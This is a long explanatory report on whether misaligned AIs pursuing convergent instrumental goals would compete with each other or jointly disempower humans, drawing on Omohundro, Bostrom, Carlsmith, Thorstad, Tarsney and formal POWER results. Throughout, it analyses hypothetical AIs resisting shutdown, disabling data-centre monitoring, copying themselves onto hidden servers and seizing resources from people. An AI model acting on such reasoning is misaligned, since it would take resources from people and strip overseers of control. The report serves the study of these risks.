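# Rivalry among misaligned AIs over resources: whether convergent goals lead to conflict or to a common front against humans

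## Convergent goals and the two predictions drawn from them

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. A central worry in AI safety is that a very capable misaligned AI would push people aside to get the energy, materials and computing power it needs. If several such AIs existed, each with its own goals, they would need the same resources and might fight over them. They might also work together to take power from humans, who hold most of those resources today. Both predictions start from the same argument about what almost any goal requires.

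A misaligned AI system competently pursues something its designers did not want, so not every failure counts as misalignment. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrated the distinction with an AI that trades shares (Carlsmith 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*). If the system tries to make money and loses it by misjudging a stock, it has the right goal but lacks skill. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. The paper also gives the fullest version of the argument for worry.

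A misaligned AI also need not seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of them during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the AI has not tried to seize more computers or to stop engineers from overriding it. The argument therefore needs instrumental convergence to get from flawed goals to a struggle for power.

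### Why different goals call for the same means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, someone who buys a plane ticket usually wants it only as a way to get to another city. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as survival and resources.

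The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential statement of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, that the robot has a reason to resist being switched off because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, though none of this behaviour is part of its goal.

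The argument that resources are a convergent goal rests on physics. Every computation and every physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Omohundro concluded from this: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The reference entry *Instrumental convergence* on GreaterWrong, a website that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong, uses that sentence as its central example. The entry adds that the claim describes a default. Someone could deliberately build an AI with a small, bounded task and a penalty for side effects, and such an AI might take only what it needed.

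The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and stated it more precisely. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an AI could gather resources without one, just as people file tax returns without any urge to do so.

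Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If both theses are right, nobody can count on two powerful AIs wanting the same things in the end, or on either of them wanting what people want, but an observer can still guess some of what both AIs will try to get along the way.

Much human accumulation is about status, but Bostrom gave two reasons why an AI with no one to impress might still want more than a modest store of resources. First, with mature technology, basic matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, including faster computing, backup copies and defences. Second, getting more would become much easier, since a single self-copying space probe could in principle start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Even a slight benefit would then justify expansion. An AI that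 cared only about its home planet could use the surplus to guard the planet and make better plans for it. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had 32, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it valued.

The best-known argument for resource-seeking AI is strongest when there is only one AI, as Bostrom himself pointed out. His case for unlimited acquisition was about a "singleton", meaning an agent that faces no significant rival or opposition. For an AI that might have powerful rivals, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate the reasons for acquiring resources "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". For instance, a late starter might find that competitors had already taken everything within reach.

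Critics have also questioned the thesis itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for example, separates the claim that a means would be useful for many goals from the claim that agents would pursue it. The two predictions about several AIs assume both claims.

### From human obstacle to AI competitor

A hypothetical example on GreaterWrong pairs an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants as much diamond as possible, because the two products have almost nothing in common; a diamond might contain no iron. Yet the best way to carry energy to a diamond plant is probably much the same as the best way to carry it to a paperclip factory. Both AIs want power lines, computers and machinery, and both want to keep working without interruption. We will assume that the two are about equally capable and that neither bears anyone ill will.

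The first case involves only the paperclip AI and humanity, without the diamond AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contains a short version of the standard inference that, because power and resources help with most goals, a misaligned AI has a reason to disempower humanity and will do so if it can.

1. The paperclip AI wants paperclips, and its goal gives no weight to human welfare.
2. More energy, matter, computing power and control would let it make more paperclips.
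3. Humans hold most of these things and use them for other purposes.
4. Humans can also get in the way. They could shut the AI down, retrain it, or build another AI that competes with it.
5. The paperclip AI would therefore end up with more paperclips if humans held less and could interfere less.
6. If it can bring this about, and expects to gain more by doing so than by leaving humans alone or dealing with them, it will.

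Nothing in the list requires malice. Humans matter to the paperclip AI only because they hold useful things and might cause trouble. Bostrom observed in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources".

Step 6 matters more than the short versions of the argument suggest. Steps 1 to 5 give the AI a reason to act against humans, but it may have a stronger reason not to. Shulman (2010) made this point in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* about AIs that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. Such an AI is less likely to win, so it has less motive to try. Shulman considered the key factor to be how much the AI expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict.

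The same argument applies if the diamond AI takes the place of the humans. The paperclip AI's goal gives no weight to diamonds, and more resources would still let it make more paperclips. The diamond AI holds some of those resources and uses them to make diamonds. It can also get in the way, for example by breaking into the paperclip AI's computers or reaching a new energy source first. So the paperclip AI would do better if the diamond AI held less and could interfere less, and it will act on this if the expected gain is greater than that of the alternatives. The argument also applies with the two AIs' roles reversed.

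This extension is faithful to the original idea. Omohundro (2007) had already linked the resource drive to "a variety of competitive behaviors" in the abstract of a companion paper. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote more bluntly that if others have resources, AI systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The "others" could be anyone. He added that systems will prefer to acquire resources quickly, partly because whoever gets them first can keep the rest from using them.

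The argument may in one respect apply more strongly to another AI than to people. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, holds that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would want to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none. Each additional one might force it to divide the available resources further, or might destroy it. On this view, one of its main reasons to worry about humans is that they might build such a competitor.

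Carlsmith describes an experiment that shows a small version of competitive acquisition. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders had no obvious direct use for the ramps, but seekers could use them to get past the hiders' walls, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. An agent with an opponent can therefore gain from holding things it has no use for itself.

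The example has limits. Carlsmith noted that it is unclear how much planning to credit to these simple systems. OpenAI also designed the teams as opponents, so one team's success was the other's failure. By contrast, neither the paperclip AI nor the diamond AI has a final goal that involves the other, and if there were plenty of everything, neither would have reason to care what the other did.

### Common front, conflict or division

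When the six steps are applied to humanity, the two AIs share a target. People own the power stations, the chip factories and the land, and they control the law and the police. Neither AI could gain more from any other target. People might also shut down or retrain either AI, and both would benefit from removing that risk. This leads to the first prediction, a common front in which AIs with different goals act together to take power from humans.

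If the steps are applied to the AIs themselves, the prediction is conflict among them, because they want the same resources. The diamond AI and the paperclip AI would each like the other's share, since anything one controls is unavailable for the other's goal.

Carlsmith's report allows for both predictions. He wrote that misaligned systems would be competing for power with humans "and with each other", but also that one such system might compete or, perhaps, cooperate with others. He warned against assuming that competition among AIs would by itself protect people, pointing out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world. Both predictions could also come true if the AIs first joined forces against humans and then fought each other.

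Comparing the two predictions requires distinguishing rivalry from conflict. Two agents are rivals when one's gain in resources or power reduces what the other can achieve. Conflict is fighting, sabotage or seizure that leaves the parties with less in total than a settlement would. Suppose a power station produces 100 megawatts, and either AI could use all of it. Every megawatt used to make paperclips is unavailable for making diamonds, so the two are rivals even if neither attacks the other. If they fight over the station and destroy a fifth of its capacity, they are in conflict, and only 80 megawatts remain for the winner.

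The six steps establish, at most, that the AIs are rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed, which leaves room for mutual gain as well as conflict. The paperclip AI and the diamond AI fit that description because they compete for each megawatt, but both are worse off if the power station burns.

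Writers do not always distinguish rivalry from conflict. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), for example, warns that AIs might come into conflict over scarce resources, and uses "goal conflict" for any case in which an agent's goal clashes with the goals of others who might stop it. Two AIs could be in that position for a very long time without fighting, so "goal conflict" is closer to what this report calls rivalry.

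Rivalry need not lead to conflict, so a third possible outcome is a negotiated division. The two AIs could agree to take 50 megawatts each. Omohundro, whose account of the resource drive includes murder, also saw a reason for rivals to settle. In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, the abstract of a talk, Omohundro (2009) considered intelligent entities that can redesign their own physical structure. Such an entity would tend to make itself compact and energy-efficient if it were alone, but if it faced a competitor, it would make itself so complicated that the competitor had to waste resources on observing and modelling it. He called the result "Mutually Assured Distraction". Because it would use up everyone's resources, all sides would have an incentive to find a peaceful arrangement. Whether rivals would reach one depends on how much they would lose by fighting and on whether they can agree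 on terms and keep to them.

A division between the AIs could give them 45 megawatts each and leave people with ten, or give them 50 each and leave people with nothing. Omohundro's abstract offers a little support for the first possibility. He suggested that some weaker entities could coexist with stronger ones because posing a hard problem is easier than solving it, so a weak party can make itself hard to overcome. This is only a sketch, and it depends on the assumption, widely held in computer science but unproven, that some problems are far harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

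A footnote in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports the opposite prediction. It responds to the hope that a balance among several superintelligences would keep any one of them from dominating. The argument is that once a coalition had agreed on how to divide the reachable resources, its members would not want to negotiate a new division with newcomers. They would presumably see humans asking for a share the same way.

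The second kind of division overlaps with a common front. Two AIs that have taken the power station from its human owners still have to settle how to divide its electricity, and they are as much rivals over it as before.

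## When wanting the same resources makes AIs rivals

The paperclip AI and the diamond AI are rivals over the power station because a megawatt that runs one factory cannot run the other at the same time. But if the paperclip AI discovers how to get 10% more electricity out of the same turbines, it can share the method with the diamond AI and still use it itself. Wanting the same thing makes two AIs rivals only if one AI's use leaves less for the other and there is too little for both.

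### Rival resources and shareable means

Energy, matter, chips and land are rival resources, meaning that one AI's use leaves less for others, while knowledge and software can be shared because copying them leaves the original intact. Some convergent goals can be served by either kind. Better thinking, for instance, might come from a new algorithm, which any number of AIs could run, or from more chips, which they would have to split.

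Freedom from human control is mostly shareable, since protecting one AI from being switched off doesn't make another less safe. An AI that disables the monitoring of a whole data centre frees every AI running there, but one that copies itself onto hidden servers frees only itself and takes up chips that others might want.

Two AIs can also be rivals when their final goals are fully compatible. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagined one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they are probably at odds if each project might fail for lack of energy.

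Suppose there are 100 objects in this example, and it takes one unit of energy to paint an object and one to cut it into a cube. With 200 units, the painter and the cutter both get everything they want. With 120 units, painting all the objects leaves enough energy to cut only 20 cubes. The goals are the same in both cases, and only the supply has changed. If one person wanted everything red and the other wanted everything blue, no amount of energy would satisfy both.

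Rivalry over energy can spread to things the two AIs could otherwise share. The paperclip AI might keep its turbine method secret, because the extra electricity would help the diamond AI compete for the next power station. As Grace notes, the value of doing a competitive task well depends on doing it better than one's opponent.

### A model of an agent that takes what it can use

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models mathematically how far a single agent would go to get resources. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. A utility function scores the state of each region, and the agent picks the feasible plan that leads to the highest total score at the end.

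The main results concern regions whose state does not affect the agent's score. The paper defines a "cheap lunch" as a plan that preserves the resources it relies on and at some point yields extra ones. The idea is modeled on solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. Suppose a cheap lunch exists in one of these regions, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. The same can happen when the agent cares a little about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's score by at most 5 points, and the proceeds would add 8 points elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

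Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, but only in the regions it cares about.

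Now suppose humans live in a region that the agent does not care about. As long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as there are bits in the human region, the agent will burn all the human bits, or all but one. To see why, imagine a plan that leaves two human bits unburned:

- If a 0 remains somewhere the agent cares about, it could burn one human bit and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. The plan was not optimal.
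- If no 0 remains there, the agent must have burned some bits that it cared about, because the human region alone could not have supplied enough energy to flip all the 0s. It could have burned a human bit instead, and used the second one to set the spared bit to 1 if necessary. Again, the plan was not optimal.

Even if the agent gives the human region some weight, it still sets many of the region's bits to 1 and burns the rest, so it does not preserve the pattern of 0s and 1s the residents preferred.

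In this model, the agent trades and cooperates only as long as that gains it more than taking resources by force or other means. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, found this unsurprising, since nobody expects an agent that cares nothing for humanity to treat people well. He also objected that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. If they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it from elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of using the model as evidence about AIs in general, though a large weight would still not make the agent respect what the residents want.

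In the model, an agent that is indifferent to its neighbours has a motive to strip their region for resources, and those neighbours could be AIs. If the diamond AI's factories stood in the region that the paperclip AI is indifferent to, the paperclip AI would have the same reason to strip it. Two agents also could not both get energy from the same bit, because a burned bit stays burned.

The model lacks a second agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it covers other agents only if we assume that the first can already predict the results of its actions in regions where others live. The diamond AI might defend its factories, retaliate or offer a deal, and each would change what the paperclip AI gains by attacking. The model also treats technology as another resource. This is harmless with one agent, but with two it matters that both can use the same design, while only one can use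 a given joule of energy.

### Four conditions for rivalry

Whether two AIs are rivals in practice depends on how much each needs, how quickly supply can grow, how far ahead they plan, and whether they need the same inputs.

Suppose 100 units of energy are available and two AIs each need 30 to achieve their goals completely. Together they use only 60, so neither loses anything when the other takes its share, and they are not rivals. Four such AIs would need 120 units, and at least one would go short. AIs with modest goals can therefore become rivals just because there are more of them.

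Now suppose each of the two AIs could make good use of all 100 units of energy. However they split it, whether 50–50 or 70–30, they are rivals because one can gain a unit only if the other loses one.

Who holds the energy at the start also matters. If people hold 60 of the 100 units, the two AIs that need 30 each have only 40 between them, and taking 20 from people would satisfy both. If both AIs want everything, taking all 60 units from people would give them more to divide, but they would still be rivals.

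Grace lists easily satisfied goals as an exception to the claim that goal-directed AIs would want to control everything. The exception is narrower than it looks, because even the AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its work. But the benefit of extra checking can be very small. Suppose 30 units of resources give an AI a 99% chance of success and ten more would raise this to 99.5%. The AI has a use for those ten units, but even a modest downside or risk would deter it from seeking them.

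Larger ambitions can also take more effort and resources than they are worth. Grace writes that controlling the universe would, all else equal, help someone find romance, but it is so difficult and takes so many resources that nobody looking for romance should consider it. A capable AI might find taking over much easier than a person would. How much easier is an empirical question, and she doubts it would be easy enough to make takeover the best plan for most goals.

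A shortage can be temporary if supply grows faster than demand. Suppose the two AIs each need 60 units this year and only 100 exist. If their needs grow by 5% a year and supply grows by 20% a year, in two years they will want about 132 units and 144 will be available. For AIs with unlimited goals, the shortage never ends, because they want whatever there is.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the optimistic view, which they attribute to Tipler, that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Collecting sunlight may well be easier in the asteroid belt, but an agent could do that and also strip the Earth, where each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. Abundance elsewhere protects people only if taking what they have would be more effort than it is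 worth.

The same reasoning applies between AIs, except that the diamond AI may be able to defend itself about as well as the paperclip AI can attack, so taking its power station could easily use more resources than building another. While there is still room to build, two AIs with unlimited goals may have little reason to take each other's property, even though both eventually want all of it.

**How far ahead the AIs plan.** Grace argues that only goals about the distant future give an agent reason to transform the world. For example, a chess player who only wants to win the current game has no reason to spend it building up resources that would improve their play later. She adds that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so companies may have limited reason to train AIs with very long-term goals.

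Researchers often describe an agent's patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose an AI can give up 1 unit of output now to build a generator that will produce 3 units ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.8, the future output is worth only about 0.3 units today, so the AI does not build the generator. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth about 2.7 units, so the AI builds it.

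In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues conjectured that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal behaviour tends to involve "accumulating resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Those agents would include other AIs. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* criticises Turner and colleagues for offering little argument to connect this conjecture to the theorems they proved.

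AIs that plan only for the short term have less reason to stockpile resources, but they can still have reason to compete for them. Two AIs that must each finish a job tonight may both want the same chips, even if neither cares who owns them next week.

Rivalry depends partly on whether the AIs need the same inputs. Our two AIs compete for electricity, chips and machinery but not for ore. If the diamond AI ran entirely on a geothermal plant too remote to connect to the grid, they would not compete for electricity either. Better technology tends to increase the overlap in what AIs need, since an AI that can turn almost any matter and energy into what it needs can use almost anything another AI holds.

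### Is power itself rivalrous?

Many writers sum up the convergent goals as a desire for power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines power in a way that leaves open whether one party can gain it only if another loses it. On his definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of "lotteries", meaning sets of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

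One agent's power, in this sense, does not necessarily reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each friend could therefore get any pizza with certainty, so all of them have absolute power at once.

Misaligned AIs with different goals are unlikely to defer to one another. Tarsney writes that when agents want different things and will not defer, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can secure the outcome it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. He offers this as a plausible observation and leaves for future work the formal question of when agents in general have reason to disempower each other.

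His theorems concern what we can predict about an agent when we know nothing about its goals. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose the option with more lotteries. Real choices rarely look like this, because most options open some possibilities and close others.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take the first position, because the second would leave a one-in-six chance of the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance of success rather than one in three. Which position gives more power therefore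 depends on the agent's goals, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem. Two AIs with different goals might therefore seek different kinds of power and interfere with each other less than we would expect from knowing only that both want power.

The prediction works best for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would find such power tempting unless its prospects were already very good or it stood to lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks that convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking it is risky.

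This is a problem for both predictions about several AIs, because they assume such a world. An AI with a real chance of total control is easier to predict, but it also has the most reason to disempower the other AIs. Two AIs with different goals cannot both have the final say unless they defer to one another, like the friends with the pizza.

### Would AIs actually pursue resources?

So far we have assumed that an AI with a use for more resources would try to get them. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that leading defences of convergence do not establish this, at least not to a degree that would threaten humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. For the argument from convergence to work, AIs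 must want so much power that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

Misalignment alone does not guarantee this. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The argument depends on AIs caring far too little about human disempowerment, or valuing something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that training can produce flawed goals, but he thinks the known examples involve very simple systems or mild flaws. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and the model refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o is an old model and a good answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show how a system would behave with access to real resources.

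Thorstad also challenges the mathematical support for convergence. Turner and colleagues showed that, for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, it is better to keep more options open, and they inferred that most agents would avoid being switched off. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. Dreamland contains many options, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there. If they would, there is an easy way to make them harmless, but if they would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting options is not a good guide to their behaviour.

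Thorstad's deeper objection is that a count of possible goals is little evidence of which goals an agent is likely to have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he puts on those two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. The values he got from his upbringing weren't random, and neither are the goals an AI gets from training.

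The best reply is Tarsney's response to Thorstad's 2024 paper. Tarsney argues that we don't need to be confident that an AI will seek power to worry about it, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough. Some AIs might be averse to seeking power, but if we know nothing about their goals, we have no more reason to expect aversion than attraction.

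This reply is convincing only if we are that ignorant. Tarsney is careful not to claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and he says it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to remove reliably. The disagreement is therefore mostly about training, not mathematics. Thorstad is right that convergence gives little reason to expect a catastrophe if training reliably produces restraint. But if training often fails in ways that developers do not notice, Tarsney's more modest result is enough to justify concern, especially about AIs that could realistically take control.

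If Thorstad's objection holds, it weakens both the prediction that AIs will form a common front against humans and the prediction that they will fight each other. Either outcome requires AIs that want more resources badly enough to risk an attack. Two AIs that pursue computing power only as most people pursue a salary have little reason to take that risk, though they might still bid against each other for chips.

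Restraint may not weaken the two predictions equally, however. An AI that holds back because it cares about people might still be willing to seize another AI's factories. Its restraint would then make a common front against humans less likely, but might not reduce conflict between AIs. An AI that holds back because its goals are modest has little reason to attack anyone.

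## Measuring how one agent's power costs another

Whether the diamond AI loses when the paperclip AI gains power depends partly on how power is defined. Several researchers have tried to answer this question using POWER, a formal measure of how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. They capitalize the term to distinguish it from the everyday word.

### POWER for a single agent

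Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined POWER for an agent that is alone in its environment. The agent moves between states, such as "running the power station" or "switched off". A reward function gives every state a score and stands for one possible goal. The POWER of a state comes from the following calculation:

1. Draw a reward function at random from some chosen distribution.
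2. Find the most reward the agent could collect from this state onwards, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor γ.
3. Subtract the reward for the starting state, since the agent did nothing to earn it.
4. Rescale the result so that it is roughly a reward per step. Otherwise a patient agent's total would grow without limit.
5. Repeat for the other reward functions and take the average.

In symbols, with V* for the best achievable total and R for the reward function:

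POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off for good stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With ten states to choose from, its POWER would be 10/11. Each new option adds POWER, but less than the one before.

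The result depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal in the distribution valued only being switched off, the "off" state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compared goals in groups, each containing every way of assigning the same set of scores to different states. If one position offers copies of all another's options plus some extra ones, at least as many goals in each group favour it as favour the other. This is a count of possible goals, so Thorstad's objection to such counts applies. Tarsney's point also still holds, because although POWER gives each position a single number, a particular agent's goal may favour a position with less POWER.

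None of this involves a second agent. The paper's conjecture that far-sighted agents accumulate resources at others' expense was an extrapolation, and the paper acknowledged that there was not yet a formal understanding of "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

### Turner's conjecture about advanced agents

Turner's broader version of the idea, the catastrophic convergence conjecture, is that goals out of line with ours tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because they give an agent reasons to seek power. Two power-seeking agents might grow for a long time without meeting, like two robots on opposite sides of a planet, but eventually each will be in the other's way. This is true even if their goals have the same description, since two agents that each want to drink as much coffee as possible compete for the same coffee.

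In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner set out to formalise part of the intuition that most agents will "fight over resources" once they are "sufficiently advanced".

What you can achieve depends on what other agents do, which makes power difficult to measure. Their example is a team project, where you can get the best possible result if your teammates follow your every instruction and may get the worst if they sabotage you. Usually they do neither, because they have their own aims for the project. Turner wrote in the comments that he first thought of measuring what an agent could achieve despite everyone else's best efforts to stop it, but decided that this wasn't quite right.

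Instead, he and Stavrianos hold the other players' strategies fixed. Each player draws a goal at random, knowing how likely the others are to have each possible goal, and then all players act at once. A strategy is a rule that tells a player how to act for each goal it might have. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect from its best action, given the others' strategies, averaged over the goals it might have:

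POWER(player, strategies) = average over the player's goals of [expected reward from its best action]

POWER in this sense measures a player's opportunity, so a player that could do well but chooses badly has the same POWER as one that chooses well against the same opponents.

### The constant-sum theorem

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same total, c, whatever they do. Stavrianos and Turner proved that in any such game the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum is exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already choosing a best response to the others for each of its possible goals.

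The proof is short:

1. A player's best action earns at least as much as the action it actually takes, so its POWER is at least its expected reward.
2. Adding this up over all players, total POWER is at least total expected reward.
3. In a constant-sum game, total expected reward is c.
4. The two totals are equal only if nobody could improve on what they are doing, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

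Stavrianos and Turner illustrated the theorem with chess. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a draw counts as a win for Black, then c is 0. In a game between two beginners, both play so badly that a perfect player could beat either of them. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although only one of them will win. If both played perfectly, the winning side would have a POWER of 1 and the losing side −1, for a total of 0.

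The power station works the same way. Suppose the two AIs always split its 100 megawatts between them, and each decides whether to watch the switches, which takes no resources. If both watch or neither does, they get 50 megawatts each. If only one watches, it diverts electricity to itself and gets 80.

| Who watches | Paperclip AI gets | Diamond AI gets | Paperclip AI's POWER | Diamond AI's POWER | Total POWER |
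|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Paperclip AI only | 80 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

When neither AI watches, either could get 80 megawatts by starting to watch, so the total of 160 counts some megawatts twice. When the paperclip AI starts watching, its own POWER stays at 80, because that figure already reflected its best move, but the diamond AI's POWER falls from 80 to 50. Stavrianos wrote in the comments that playing better doesn't raise your own POWER but reduces your opponents'.

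He and Turner concluded that one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's, which they called power-scarcity. As agents get smarter and miss fewer opportunities, their combined POWER falls towards the fixed total, leaving less room for anyone to gain without someone else losing.

Adam Shimi commented that the theorem seemed to formalize the obvious point that not everyone can win a game with a fixed prize. Turner replied that he had first guessed that total POWER in such games is always constant, and the theorem shows that guess to be wrong. Shimi was somewhat more excited about the idea after this reply. Daniel Kokotajlo found it odd that total POWER is higher when everyone plays worse, though nobody is better off, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner preferred to keep the definition. The behavior Kokotajlo found odd is harmless as long as nobody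 treats POWER as a measure of how well the players are doing.

The constant-sum assumption is a bigger problem for our purposes. The theorem assumes that every gain is someone else's loss, so we can't use it to find out whether that is true of a paperclip AI and a diamond AI. The assumption also rules out a fight that damages the station, which would shrink the total, and a better turbine that one AI invents and shares, which would increase it. The theorem is therefore about rivalry over a fixed stock, where the AIs would save nothing by settling.

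Stavrianos and Turner hoped to cover the cases between constant-sum games and games where all players have identical rewards. They suspected that players with identical rewards can all have the most POWER possible at once, and they expected scarcity to increase as goals diverge. When a commenter asked whether power-scarcity holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos answered that this was only a conjecture. The commenter also pointed out that in real life new ideas can create new options, which a game with a fixed list of moves does not capture.

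### Two agents on a grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo tested the idea by simulation, without assuming a constant sum, in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), the third part of a series. They used gridworlds, small boards where an agent can move one cell at a time or stay put. Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents a powerful AI that learns much faster.

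The training has a fixed order:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent. Each function assigns a random score between 0 and 1 to every joint state, meaning every combination of the two agents' positions.
2. Train H to collect as much reward as possible while A moves at random. At this stage H is like a person living in a world without advanced AI.
3. Freeze H's behaviour, and train A to collect as much reward as possible given exactly how H will move.
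4. Calculate how much future reward each agent gets from every joint state.
5. Repeat with many pairs of reward functions, and average the results.

For H, the formula is:

POWER of H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

V_H is the total reward H collects by following its old habits after A has learned to respond to them. A's POWER has the same form, using A's own rewards and behaviour. Unlike the original definition, the formula for H does not assume that H acts as well as it could.

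Each joint state has two POWER values, one per agent, and Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between them across all states. A correlation of 1 would mean the two values rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 would mean one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

They began with a 3×3 grid, which has 81 joint states. The two agents could share a cell and could not block each other. When their goals were identical, the correlation was exactly 1. H even had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and A was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because A was better at pursuing their shared goal.

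When the goals were statistically unrelated, the correlation fell to about −0.5. H did best when it was in the centre, where it had the most moves available, and A was in a corner. A also did best in the centre, but H's position made almost no difference to it because it could predict H's fixed habits and work around them. Harris and Suo use the term "instrumental misalignment-by-default" for this pattern, in which a position that is good for one agent tends to be bad for the other even though their final goals are unrelated.

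They then tested how similar the goals had to be for the effect to disappear, by giving the agents identical goals in some fraction of the draws and unrelated goals in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the goals correlated at about 0.2, meaning the agents shared a goal in roughly one draw out of five. This figure depends on how the goals were mixed. Correlation is also an imperfect measure of agreement between goals, because A's favourite states could be H's worst even if the two agreed about most others.

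### The maze and the blocked corridor

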